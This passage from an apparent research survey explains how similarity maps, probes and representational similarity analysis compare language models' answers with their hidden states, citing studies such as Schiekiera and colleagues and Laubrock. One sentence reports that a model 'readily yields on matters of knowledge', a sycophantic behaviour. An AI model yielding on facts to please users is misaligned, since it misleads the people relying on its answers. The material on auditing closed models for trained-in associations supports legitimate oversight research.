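|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 |
| **rat** | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| **meow** | (−1, 3) | (−1, 9) | 1 |

From the first network to the second, the cosine between "cat" and "rat" falls from 0.71 to 0.32, while the cosine between "cat" and "meow" rises from 0.45 to 0.91. The word closer to "cat" therefore changes from "rat" to "meow", although both networks give the same outputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves that rotating a set of points preserves the order of their similarities, while stretching them unevenly can change it. A researcher could detect the stretch by computing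 triads from the hidden states, but not from the outputs alone.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every perfect solution for networks of this kind consisting only of two layers, in *Not all solutions are created equal*. In a task that required the network to place items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden states, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix had a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy. They also moved step by step through the perfect solutions to a task and correlated the similarity matrices along the way, a comparison known as representational similarity analysis. Among the less constrained solutions, the correlations rose and fell unpredictably even though the network's function never changed.

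They also found that requiring the network to withstand small random errors in its weights as well as possible removes this freedom. The expected damage from such errors grows with the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the hidden states and the second table of weights. In the example, M raises this sum from 18 to about 97, so the stretched network is much more sensitive to these errors. The networks that minimise the sum all have the same similarity matrix, and it reflects the task. Requiring resistance to noise in the inputs or good performance on new examples doesn't have this effect. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore push networks towards similar geometries.

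It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Braun and colleagues trained a network with a nonlinear step between its two layers to recognise handwritten digits. They then rearranged its hidden states into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it gave to any training image. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has many more layers and rescales the hidden state before each one. M and its inverse cancel exactly only where there is nothing but a weighted average between two matrices, which happens in part of the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens. They don't cancel for the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, because an uneven stretch would change the rescaling.

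Later layers could still learn to undo a distortion approximately, and a hidden state could contain large numbers that later layers hardly use. So identical answers don't guarantee identical geometry in a transformer either. But the proof that almost any geometry is possible covers only the simple networks.

### Anderson's argument and the replies

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images in a form like a picture or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the matter. A theory of what people store needs a theory of the process that uses it before it can predict anything, and a suitable change in the process can make up for a change in what is stored. In the example above, one system could store the original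 hidden states and choose the word with the higher cosine. Another could store the stretched ones, divide the second number by three before computing the cosine, and make the same choice every time.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support such a broad conclusion. One fallacy he listed was assuming that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories. In a language model, if "cat" and "rat" were stored as exactly the same state, no later process could separate them, so a model that treats the two words differently in the same context must store them as different states. Answers can therefore show which distinctions a model makes, though not necessarily how far apart it places the things it distinguishes.

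Another reply is that some processes are more plausible than others. Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* compares a list of coordinates with a drawing of the same lines. Both contain the information needed to find where two lines cross, but a person can see the crossing in the drawing and must solve a pair of equations to find it from the list. Differences in speed and in typical errors can therefore favour one theory over another. Pylyshyn, who took part in the imagery debate, accepted that representation and process can in principle be traded off against each other, but he believed that experiments could still help to tell them apart. Response times are of little help with language models, but the fixed number of layers limits how elaborate a compensating process can be.

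Anderson allowed that simplicity and efficiency could narrow the choice between combinations of representation and process, and he made an exception for decisive physiological data. The hidden states of an open model are roughly that kind of data. An auditor of a closed model has no such data and can rule out some combinations, but many will remain.

### When no single map fits

Even as a summary of the answers alone, a map can fail. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned whether similarity is a distance at all. The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, but people in his studies judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. He proposed that people compare features:

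$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here S(a,b) is how similar a is to b. The three terms measure the features that a and b share, those that only a has and those that only b has, weighted by θ, α and β. As an invented example, suppose the features China and North Korea share are worth 5, China's own features 6 and North Korea's own features 2, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2, and that of China to North Korea is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2. Similarity can therefore be lower when the better-known country comes first, because its own features, which are worth more, then get the larger weight.

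Tversky also found that people's choices depend on the alternatives. When asked to pick the country most similar to Austria, people tended to choose Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if the other options were Sweden and Norway.

Anchored triads can reveal answers that no map can fit. Suppose a model answers that "cat" is closer to "rat" than to "meow", "rat" is closer to "meow" than to "cat", and "meow" is closer to "cat" than to "rat". The distance between "cat" and "rat" would then have to be shorter than itself, so no map can agree with all three answers, however many dimensions it has. Mapping software would still produce a map and treat at least one answer as an error. Before trusting a map, a researcher can count how often a model's answers form a cycle like this.

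Free association can also be asymmetric, since "leash" may bring up "dog" much more often than "dog" brings up "leash". The table of replies records this difference, but a similarity matrix made from its rows is symmetric and loses it. Cosines between hidden states are symmetric too, so any asymmetry in a model's answers must come from how the model uses those states.

Context can have the same effect as M in the earlier example. If a question makes the second number in each hidden state count three times as much, "meow" overtakes "rat" without any change in what the model stores. A map averaged over many contexts helps predict typical answers, but it may not match the model's answers in any particular context.

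### Why trained models may be easier to map

The algebra covers every possible network, but training produces only some of them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained systems arrive at similar geometries. In one of the studies it describes, Schnaus and colleagues matched categories in an image model to categories in a language model without any paired examples, using only how near or far apart the categories were in each model. In a small test with ten categories, they matched up to 100% correctly. An image classifier built on the same principle labelled 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. These results would hardly be possible if each model's geometry were arbitrary.

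Ramidi and Scharp doubt some researchers' view that the shared geometry reveals the structure of reality itself. The geometry could instead come from the training methods, or from people having produced all the data. An auditor doesn't need to settle this debate, because a closed model trained by similar methods on similar text would probably share the geometry either way.

The resemblance has limits. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the hidden states of language models on 800 reasoning problems, using a score that reaches 1 when two sets of states match apart from orientation and size. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier trained on the hidden states could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. In a separate comparison, models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 against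 one another, higher than the 0.612 for trained models, so a high score can come from the design of the networks rather than anything they learned. These scores are for whole problems and may differ for single words.

An auditor could use the average similarity matrix of several open models as a first guess about a closed one. The guess will be worst where the closed model differs from the others, which is also where any unusual association would be. Researchers can use open models to measure how much a model's own answers improve on this guess.

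## What probing and representational similarity analysis show when the model is open

With an open model, researchers can save the hidden states and examine them directly, mostly in two ways. Probing tests whether a particular property, such as being an animal, can be read from the hidden states. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between concepts in one system with the pattern in another.

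### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish animals from other things. The researcher labels a few thousand words as animal or not, runs the model on each word, and saves the hidden state at one layer. A training procedure then searches for weights, one for each number in the hidden state, that make the weighted sum high for animals and low for everything else. Most probes use logistic regression, which turns this sum into a probability:

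$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The three invented hidden states used earlier to explain cosine similarity were cat = (2, 2, 1), rat = (2, 1, 2) and meow = (1, 2, −2). With weights (0, 0, 2) and b = 0, the sums are 2 for "cat", 4 for "rat" and −4 for "meow". The probe therefore gives a probability of 0.88 that "cat" is an animal, 0.98 for "rat" and 0.02 for "meow".

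This perfect result has no value as evidence, because with three words and three numbers per word, some set of weights will fit any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips. The same is true for a few thousand words when each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Researchers therefore judge a probe only by its performance on items it was not trained on.

The test items must also be unrelated to the training items. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether open models can tell German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Many of the AI texts were versions of the same human original, so Laubrock put each original and all its versions either in the training set or in the test set. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by recognising topics.

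A probe can find properties that cosine similarity barely reflects, because it can put all its weight on a few numbers in the hidden state. It is also mostly unaffected by the kind of stretching that changed the word closest to "cat" in the two-layer network, because its weights can compensate. For the same reasons, a probe's success provides little evidence about which concepts lie close together.

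### What a successful probe proves

A probe's success may not show that the model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the property from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, success on this task measures the probe's capacity to memorise. A probe is more credible if it does much better on the real property than on the arbitrary labels. Laubrock ran a similar check by shuffling the authorship labels, and the probes' performance fell to chance.

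Neither check shows how much the model contributed. For that, Laubrock compared the probes with classifiers that never used the model's layers. The measure was sensitivity, or d′:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC is the share of all pairs of one AI text and one human text in which the AI text gets the higher "AI" score. The function z converts that share into a position on the normal curve. If the scores are no better than guessing, d′ is 0. A d′ of 1 means 76% of pairs are in the right order, and a negative d′ means most are in the wrong order.

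On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73, and a probe trained on the average of the tokens' input embeddings, before any layer had changed them, reached 1.48. The hidden states therefore contained information about authorship, but most of it was already present in the choice of words.

The other objection is that the model may never use the information a probe finds. Researchers can test this by removing the information and checking whether the model's output changes. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, so researchers subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along this direction and let the model continue. Elazar and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) and found that how accurately a probe predicts a property is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions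 depend on it.

Usama and Chang used both steps to study whether a model will solve a reasoning problem. Probes trained on one model's hidden states predicted another model's success 66% of the time. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it.

That conclusion may be right, but the test is weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9% of the time, so the probes identified little to remove. A sign that a problem is difficult can also predict failure without helping to produce the answer.

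Removing the directions that encode a piece of information can leave the model's behaviour unchanged even though the model uses that information, because other directions may encode it too. Removal can also damage unrelated information that lies along the same directions. Researchers can check for this damage by removing the same number of random directions and comparing the effects.

### How RSA compares two systems

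Researchers must choose a property in advance to train a probe, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires only a set of items and a way to measure how similar any two of them are in each system.

The idea behind representational similarity analysis came from psychology. Shepard and Chipman argued in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970) that similar shapes should have similar mental representations, even though the representation of a square need not itself be square. They asked people to judge how similar the shapes of US states were, first from the states' names and then from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, which suggested that the remembered shapes were related to one another in much the same way as the visible ones.

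Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini turned this idea into a general method for neuroscience in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008). Neuroscientists wanted to compare brain recordings with behaviour and with computer models, but they didn't know which point in a brain scan corresponded to which number in a model. Similarity matrices avoid this problem because their rows and columns stand for the same items whether the data come from a brain, behaviour or a model.

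The calculation takes the entries above the diagonal of each matrix, one for each pair of items, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \rho\big(\mathrm{upper}(S_A),\ \mathrm{upper}(S_B)\big)$$

S_A and S_B are the similarity matrices of the two systems, and ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries. If there are n pairs without ties, and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists, then

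$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

In the invented hidden states, cat and rat are the most similar pair, followed by cat and meow, then rat and meow. Suppose a person ranks cat and meow first, cat and rat second, and rat and meow last. Two pairs have swapped places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

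In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used RSA to compare language models with brain activity and human similarity judgments. Eight people had looked at photographs in a brain scanner. The language models received only written captions of these photographs, and the people in the scanner had not seen the captions. Captions that produced similar hidden states in the models tended to describe photographs that produced similar activity in brain areas responsive to faces and bodies. The similarities between the captions' hidden states also agreed with people's judgments of how alike the photographs were.

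The two matrices can also come from the same model. Schiekiera and colleagues tested their word tasks this way, comparing a matrix built from a model's answers with one built from its hidden states.

### Where RSA can mislead

A high RSA score, like a good Procrustes fit, can come from one obvious distinction. Suresh and colleagues' 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians form 210 pairs within a group and 225 pairs across groups. If two systems both rank every pair within a group as more similar than any pair across groups, but otherwise order the pairs at random, their expected correlation is still about 0.75. A researcher who wants to know whether the two systems agree about geckos and crocodiles also has to calculate the score within each group.

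Two systems' matrices will also correlate if both systems put common words near other common words, or long texts near other long texts, whether or not they represent meaning similarly. The design of the networks can also contribute to the correlation, since Usama and Chang found that untrained models resembled one another more than trained ones did. A score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of an untrained model or of a matrix based only on word frequency.

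A few large numbers in the hidden states can also dominate the similarities. Suppose the hidden states are cat = (2, 1, 10), rat = (2, 1, −10) and meow = (−2, 1, 10), and the third number reflects something unrelated to meaning. The cosine is −0.90 between "cat" and "rat" and 0.92 between "cat" and "meow". Without the third number, the cosines would be 1 and −0.60. Subtracting the average hidden state does not fix this, because the third number varies so much from word to word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, mainly used rank correlation instead of cosine to compare hidden states, partly because cosine is sensitive to such outliers. One extreme value among thousands has little effect on a rank correlation.

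Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a related score that Usama and Chang used, can be close to its maximum simply because there are few items and each hidden state has many dimensions. Laubrock warns about this for a comparison of 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions, and treats values near 1 as weak evidence that two versions of a model represent texts in the same way.

The choice of layer can also raise the score. Bavaresco and colleagues found that agreement with people's judgments peaked in the middle layers, and for the brain data they reported the best layer for each participant. Reporting the best layer is reasonable for finding out how close the match can get, but the best of several dozen layers will look better than a typical one partly by luck. An unbiased estimate requires choosing the layer on some items and calculating the score on others.

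The prompt also changes the matrix. Xu and colleagues put examples of the task before each item and compared the resulting matrix with one made with 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. An RSA score based on a single short prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

The name "representational similarity analysis" (RSA) can also cause confusion, because the method can be applied to a model's answers as well as to its internal representations. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked people and models 40 questions about each of 240 sentences, such as how sarcastic or sentimental it was. They compared the ratings directly, then used RSA to compare which sentences had similar ratings. People and models generally agreed less in the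 RSA than in the direct comparison. For sarcastic sentences, the correlation between people and Llama-3.2 was practically zero under one prompt.

Bollepally and colleagues take this as a sign that similar outputs may come from different underlying representations. But both of their measures come from the ratings. They show that models' ratings can match people's for the average sarcastic sentence while differing on which sarcastic sentences are alike. Ratings alone can't show whether the models' hidden states differ from one another or from anything in people's heads.

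### What the methods find about concepts

Xu and colleagues studied 1,854 everyday objects with a reverse dictionary task. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model without instruction tuning, several descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and then a new description and an arrow, after which the model had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it was right 89% of the time. They took the hidden state at the last arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the concept. Because a description makes clear which sense of a word is meant, the flying bat and the baseball bat can have separate representations.

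The similarities between these hidden states predicted human judgments well. On SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than relatedness, their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.78. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, reached 0.46.

Odd-one-out choices were harder to predict. For each triad, Xu and colleagues kept the two objects with the most similar hidden states and rejected the third. This matched 52.4% of people's choices. Guessing would match a third, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 67.7%, so this method got a little over half of the way from guessing to that limit. Its predictions were least accurate where people had chosen by colour or texture. The people had seen pictures and the model had only text, so part of the gap is probably due to limits on what the model could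 learn about how things look.

The hidden states also contained information that a single similarity matrix would not capture. A cheetah and a horse can be close in speed and further apart in danger, but a similarity matrix has only one entry for the pair. To rank animals by size, Xu and colleagues drew a line from the hidden state for a very small animal to the one for a very large animal, and measured where the others fell along it. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, the median correlation between these positions and people's ratings was 0.82.

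None of this shows that the model uses these relations, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not draw on them when writing ordinary text. In a follow-up, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model uses them in the reverse dictionary task. They looked for directions shared by the middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, then removed the hidden state's component along those directions.

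At the most sensitive layers, removing the shared directions lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, so its probability fell to less than about 37% of its original value. Removing the same number of random directions did much less harm. The researchers also ran the model on a wrong description and put back only the part of the correct hidden state that lay along the shared directions. Around layer 42 of 80, this recovered 98% of the lost log-probability.

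In a further test, they took the difference between two concepts' hidden states in a prompt with one set of examples. They adjusted it to fit a prompt with other examples and added it to the hidden states there. This moved the model's preference from one concept's name towards the other's. So the relative positions of concepts, not only the information about each one, can affect what the model writes. The evidence covers naming a concept from its description and a few similar tasks, such as naming a country's capital. It doesn't show that a model doing free association will answer one concept with another that has a similar hidden state.

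Models with similar hidden states can also give different answers. Usama and Chang compared 14 models and found that pairs that gave different answers had more similar hidden states (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). The models' hidden states were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with more similarity on the easier problems, and Usama and Chang suggest that this is because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. These results concern reasoning problems, which involve more steps between question and answer than word tasks do, but an auditor still can't assume that two models with similar geometries will make the same associations.

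### What a model represents but doesn't say

Earlier, less detailed work had already found evidence of a gap between models' answers and their internal information. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families by measuring probabilities and by asking questions. In one task, they gave a model the words "The archer released the" and checked whether "arrow" was a more probable next word than "interview". They also asked the model which of the two was more likely to come next.

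Hu and Levy found that measuring a model's output probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking it questions. The two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from simply continuing a text. They concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Models also did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged each one alone, which may be a reason to prefer triads to ratings. The models they tested are now old, and their direct measurements did not use hidden states.

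Laubrock's study, from November 2026, compares answers with hidden states in six open base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training covers instruction tuning and the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Each model had to say whether a text came from a human or an AI. Laubrock calculated how much more probable "AI" was than "human" as the next word and averaged the result over both orders of the two options. The answers could then be compared with the hidden-state probes on the same d′ scale.

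The probes separated human from AI texts in every model, but the models' answers often did not. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so it tended to rate the human articles as more AI-like than the AI ones. A general bias towards one answer could not cause this, because it would shift the scores of all texts equally. On the same prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by 0.34 on average.

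Someone who could see only the model's answers would have seen very little of this, because in 23 of 36 conditions the more probable answer was the same for over 95% of the texts, and the reversed order was visible only in the probabilities.

In another task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes classified these statements as true or false almost perfectly in all six base models. Word frequencies could hardly explain this, since the judgment depends on knowing where each city is. But the answers of the base model OLMo 2 7B had a d′ of only 0.80, and those of Apertus 1.5 8B mostly put true and false statements in the wrong order, with a d′ of −0.88. Both models nearly always answered "False". After the first stage of post-training, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest possible value,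 for Apertus. Two of the other base models already judged the statements perfectly.

Activation patching showed that the improvement after post-training came only partly from the models learning to use information they already had. Laubrock replaced hidden states in each base model with those from its post-trained version. In OLMo 2, replacing only the layer 12 states for the words of the statement produced 82% of the improvement, so post-training had also changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, most of the improvement came from the states after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. The probes at the end of the prompt could not show this difference because their scores were at their maximum both before and after post-training.

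Laubrock also showed that training can change a model's answers while leaving the probe results almost the same. Adding nearly 2,000 correctly labelled German news texts to other training data made OLMo 2's answers on new news texts close to perfect. The same training pushed its answers on chat messages below chance, to a d′ of −0.58, although probes could still detect who had written the messages about as well as before. Features that mark AI writing in news articles apparently indicate human writing in chats. An auditor who finds an odd pattern in a model's associations may likewise be seeing how a small part of its training taught it to answer the question.

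A model can also represent a concept that has no bearing on what it is writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude Opus 4.1 to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey, who works at Anthropic and could read the hidden states, found that they were more similar to the model's typical state for aquariums than to its states for other unrelated words. The resemblance had faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text. People with white-box access can also look for such concepts with the logit lens, which turns intermediate hidden states into word probabilities, and sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into simpler features.

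Free association and similar tasks can detect a concept only if it affects the model's answer. The table compares these behavioural tasks with probes and RSA.

| | Probes | RSA | Behavioural tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | Whether a chosen property is readable from the hidden states of new items | Whether two systems put pairs of items in the same order of similarity | Which concepts a model connects in its answers |
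| **Need** | Hidden states and items with known labels | A similarity matrix from each system for the same items; hidden states if one matrix is to describe a model's internals | Text answers, often many for each question |
| **Miss** | Properties nobody thought to label; whether the model uses what the probe finds | Information that has little effect on overall similarity; whether similarity affects behaviour | Information that doesn't reach the answer; whether an association comes from the hidden states' geometry or from how the model handles the task |

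## Comparing a model's answers with its own hidden states

With an open model, researchers can compare a similarity matrix built from its answers with one built from its hidden states. Schiekiera and colleagues (ICML 2026) found moderate agreement between the two when models chose words from a list and weak agreement when they associated freely. The hidden states of other open models predicted a model's hidden-state similarities better than its answers did in either task.

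### How the study worked

Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-4. For the vocabulary, they started with the 6,000 most frequent nouns in film and television subtitles and kept the 5,000 most frequent ones that appeared in at least 50 sentences in a large collection of web text.

Every model did both tasks for every noun. Forced choice produced 626 words per cue from 12.5 million questions, and free association produced 630 from 5 million.

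The hidden states came from three short prompts (the question about the noun's meaning, the forced-choice instructions without the candidate words, and the free-association instructions) and from ordinary sentences. Each of the four contexts gave one similarity matrix per layer. Using 500,000 randomly chosen word pairs, the researchers correlated these matrices with the ones from the model's answers, which they had reweighted with PPMI.

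For comparison, the study included three baselines. The first two were FastText, with its fixed list of numbers for each word, and BERT, an early language model. The third baseline, the cross-model consensus, comes from the other seven models in the study. For model m and words i and j, it is

$$S^{X}_{m}(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{m' \neq m}\ \sum_{\ell} \cos\big(h_{m',\ell}(i),\ h_{m',\ell}(j)\big)$$

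where h is a word's hidden state in another model m′ at layer ℓ, and Z is the number of layers in the sum. For Llama 3.1, this is an average over 254 layers of other models. It contains nothing from Llama itself, so it shows how much someone could guess about Llama's geometry without ever using it.

### How closely the maps agree

The table gives the average correlation with a model's hidden states across all models, contexts and layers. It also shows how many of a word's nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also nearest neighbours according to each source.

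| Source of similarities | Correlation | Overlap of 5 nearest words | Overlap of 200 nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-model consensus** | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |
| **Forced choice** | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| **FastText** | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| **Free association** | 0.18 | 18% | below 18% |
| **BERT** | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |

Schiekiera and colleagues say that forced choice recovers about 58% of the consensus's alignment with the model, which is the ratio of their correlations, 0.43 and 0.74. This overstates the result, because the share of variation that one set of similarities accounts for in another is the square of the correlation. That share is about 18% for forced choice and 55% for the consensus, so by this measure forced choice recovers about a third of the consensus's alignment. Forced choice still does much better than FastText, using only the words that the model picked.

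The correlations also vary widely around the averages. The correlation with forced choice was 0.55 for Gemma 2 when the hidden states came from the forced-choice instructions, but only 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B when they came from ordinary sentences. An auditor of a closed model would not know which of these cases the model more closely resembled.

Part of the difference comes from the context. The match between forced choice and hidden states peaked about 30% of the way through the layers with the three short prompts. It was weaker with the sentences and peaked later, about 72% of the way through. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes a word's senses with the topics of the sentences. This explanation is more likely than a special link between the short prompts and the word tasks, because the baselines improved too. FastText's correlation rose from 0.15 with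 the sentences to 0.21 with the short prompts, and the consensus rose from 0.57 to about 0.8. The forced-choice answers also matched hidden states from the free-association instructions as closely as those from their own instructions.

A word's five nearest neighbours overlap with those in the hidden states by 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association. Both figures are far above chance, which would produce almost no overlap. Forced choice has a clear advantage only in the wider neighbourhood of 200 words and in the correlation over all pairs, so someone who wants to know a word's few closest associates would lose little by using free association. FastText also comes within five percentage points of forced choice on the five nearest neighbours, without querying the model.

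Schiekiera and colleagues also repeated the analysis within categories, comparing animals only with animals and feelings only with feelings. Forced choice did better than free association in 20 of 21 categories and tied in the other, words for quantities. Its lead was largest for abstract words, at 0.32 for words about thinking and 0.29 for feelings, compared with 0.15 for animals and 0.10 for food. The match was better for more common words, with a correlation of 0.37 for the least frequent third of the vocabulary, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most frequent third. Even the least frequent third consists of fairly common nouns, so the method may do worse on the rare names and technical terms that an auditor might care about.

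### Why forced choice does better

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how many replies two cues have in common. After they removed invalid answers, each cue in the forced-choice task had about 610 picks from the same 4,999 nouns. If a model picked at random, two cues would share about

$$\frac{610 \times 610}{4{,}999} \approx 74$$

picks. Two cues that share 110 are therefore more alike than average, and two that share 50 are less alike. The count carries information even about words that have little to do with each other.

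The free-association matrices are much sparser, so unrelated cues usually share few replies or none. "Bridge" may then have a similarity of zero with both "guilt" and "spoon", even if "spoon" is much closer to it in the hidden states. Most of the 12.5 million possible pairs are unrelated in this way, so they strongly influence the correlation. Closely related words share replies, which would explain why free association did nearly as well on the five nearest neighbours.

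The account also fits the improvement in the free-association maps after singular value decomposition, which merges replies that tend to occur together, so two cues can count as similar even if they share no replies. One possible explanation for the abstract nouns is that their replies are more scattered. Many animals prompt replies such as "fur" or "zoo", but "pride" and "envy" may have no such shared replies.

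But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the tasks differ in other ways. The forced-choice prompt asks for words that are "similar or closely related", while the other prompt asks for associations, and this difference in wording may favour different relations. Forced choice also accepts only nouns from the vocabulary. It asks 313 different questions about each cue, while free association asks the same question 126 times and mostly gets the same couple of dozen words back. A version of free association that accepted only the 5,000 nouns would help separate these explanations. Whichever explanation is right, an auditor is likely to learn more by asking about new combinations of words than by repeating an open question.

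### What the answers add to other models

Since the consensus matches a model's hidden states so well, the next question is whether the model's own answers add anything to it. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this by regression. They set aside 1,000 of the 5,000 nouns and used pairs of the other 4,000 to fit a formula that predicts how similar two hidden states are:

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = b_0 + b_1 S^{\text{FastText}}_{ij} + b_2 S^{\text{BERT}}_{ij} + b_3 S^{X}_{ij} + b_4 S^{\text{forced}}_{ij} + b_5 S^{\text{free}}_{ij}$$

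Each S is the similarity of words i and j according to one source, and each b is a weight that the regression learns. The fitted regression then predicted the similarities for all 499,500 pairs of held-out nouns.

With only the three baselines, the formula accounted for 56.9% of the variation in the hidden-state similarities (an R² of 0.569), averaged over models, contexts and layers. Adding forced choice raised R² by 0.022, which is about 5% of the variation the baselines left unexplained. Adding free association instead raised it by 0.002. With both, the reported average R² is 0.587, slightly below the 0.591 that forced choice alone should give, but the gain is still about 0.02. When the researchers did not subtract the average hidden state, the gain from forced choice shrank to 0.004, though it was still positive for every model.

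The gain was also uneven across the 32 combinations of model and context. For Gemma 2 with hidden states from ordinary sentences, the model's answers raised R² by 0.159, which makes up roughly a fifth of the average gain. The consensus was weakest for the sentence-based hidden states, so there was more variance left for the answers to explain.

Open models are therefore the better place to start for learning the general layout of a closed model's concepts, since they are free to inspect and give a better answer than asking the closed model 1.5 million questions. But the consensus among open models would not reveal an unusual association, such as a link that a developer had trained into the closed model between a certain town and a secret project. The closed model's own answers are the only evidence of such a link that outsiders can collect.

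Schiekiera and colleagues conclude from the regression that forced-choice answers contain structure specific to each model. That is plausible, but sensible answers from any model might produce the gain by correcting some of the errors in the consensus. The consensus gives every layer of every other model the same weight, which is unlikely to be the best way to combine them. A stricter test would replace a model's forced-choice answers with another model's and check whether the gain disappears.

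The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a cue's similarities to 1,000 other cues, using different words for training and testing. It was right 99.96% of the time for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing. However, a model's answers can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to its concepts, such as a tendency to pick the first words in a list. The classifier therefore shows that forced-choice answers are distinctive, but the regression is needed to test whether the distinctive part matches the hidden states.

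The R² gain also doesn't measure how likely the method is to find a single odd association. One odd pair among 499,500 has almost no effect on R², so a method with a small average gain might find a few strong, unusual links or none. An auditor would also have to take the regression weights from open models, because fitting them requires hidden states.

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B arrange 21 emotions. The rank correlation between their similarity matrices was 0.81, about average for the models in the study. Yet Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.20 on a measure of how readily they yield on matters of knowledge. There is no strong reason to expect a map of emotions to predict this, so the result is mainly a warning about which words to include, since a map can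 only reveal differences that involve the concepts on it.

Schiekiera and colleagues note that they studied only frequent English nouns, that the makeup of the 16-word lists may affect the results, and that their evidence is correlational. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and the forced-choice task limited their answers to ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning first. It is unknown whether the same figures hold for the largest closed models, which often reason before answering.

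### Small models, larger models and reasoning

Linhardt and colleagues provide some evidence on size. They tested 32 open models, 17 only pretrained and 15 instruction-tuned, on 2,539 anchored triads. At least 17 people had already judged each triad, and the majority's choice counted as the human answer. To get an answer from a model's hidden states, the researchers took the word with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. They also asked the instruction-tuned models the questions in words, with the options in random order.

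The table shows how often some instruction-tuned models made the same choice as the human majority. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| | Hidden states (best layer) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-2.5-0.5B** | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| **Qwen-2.5-3B** | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 0.79 | 0.79 |
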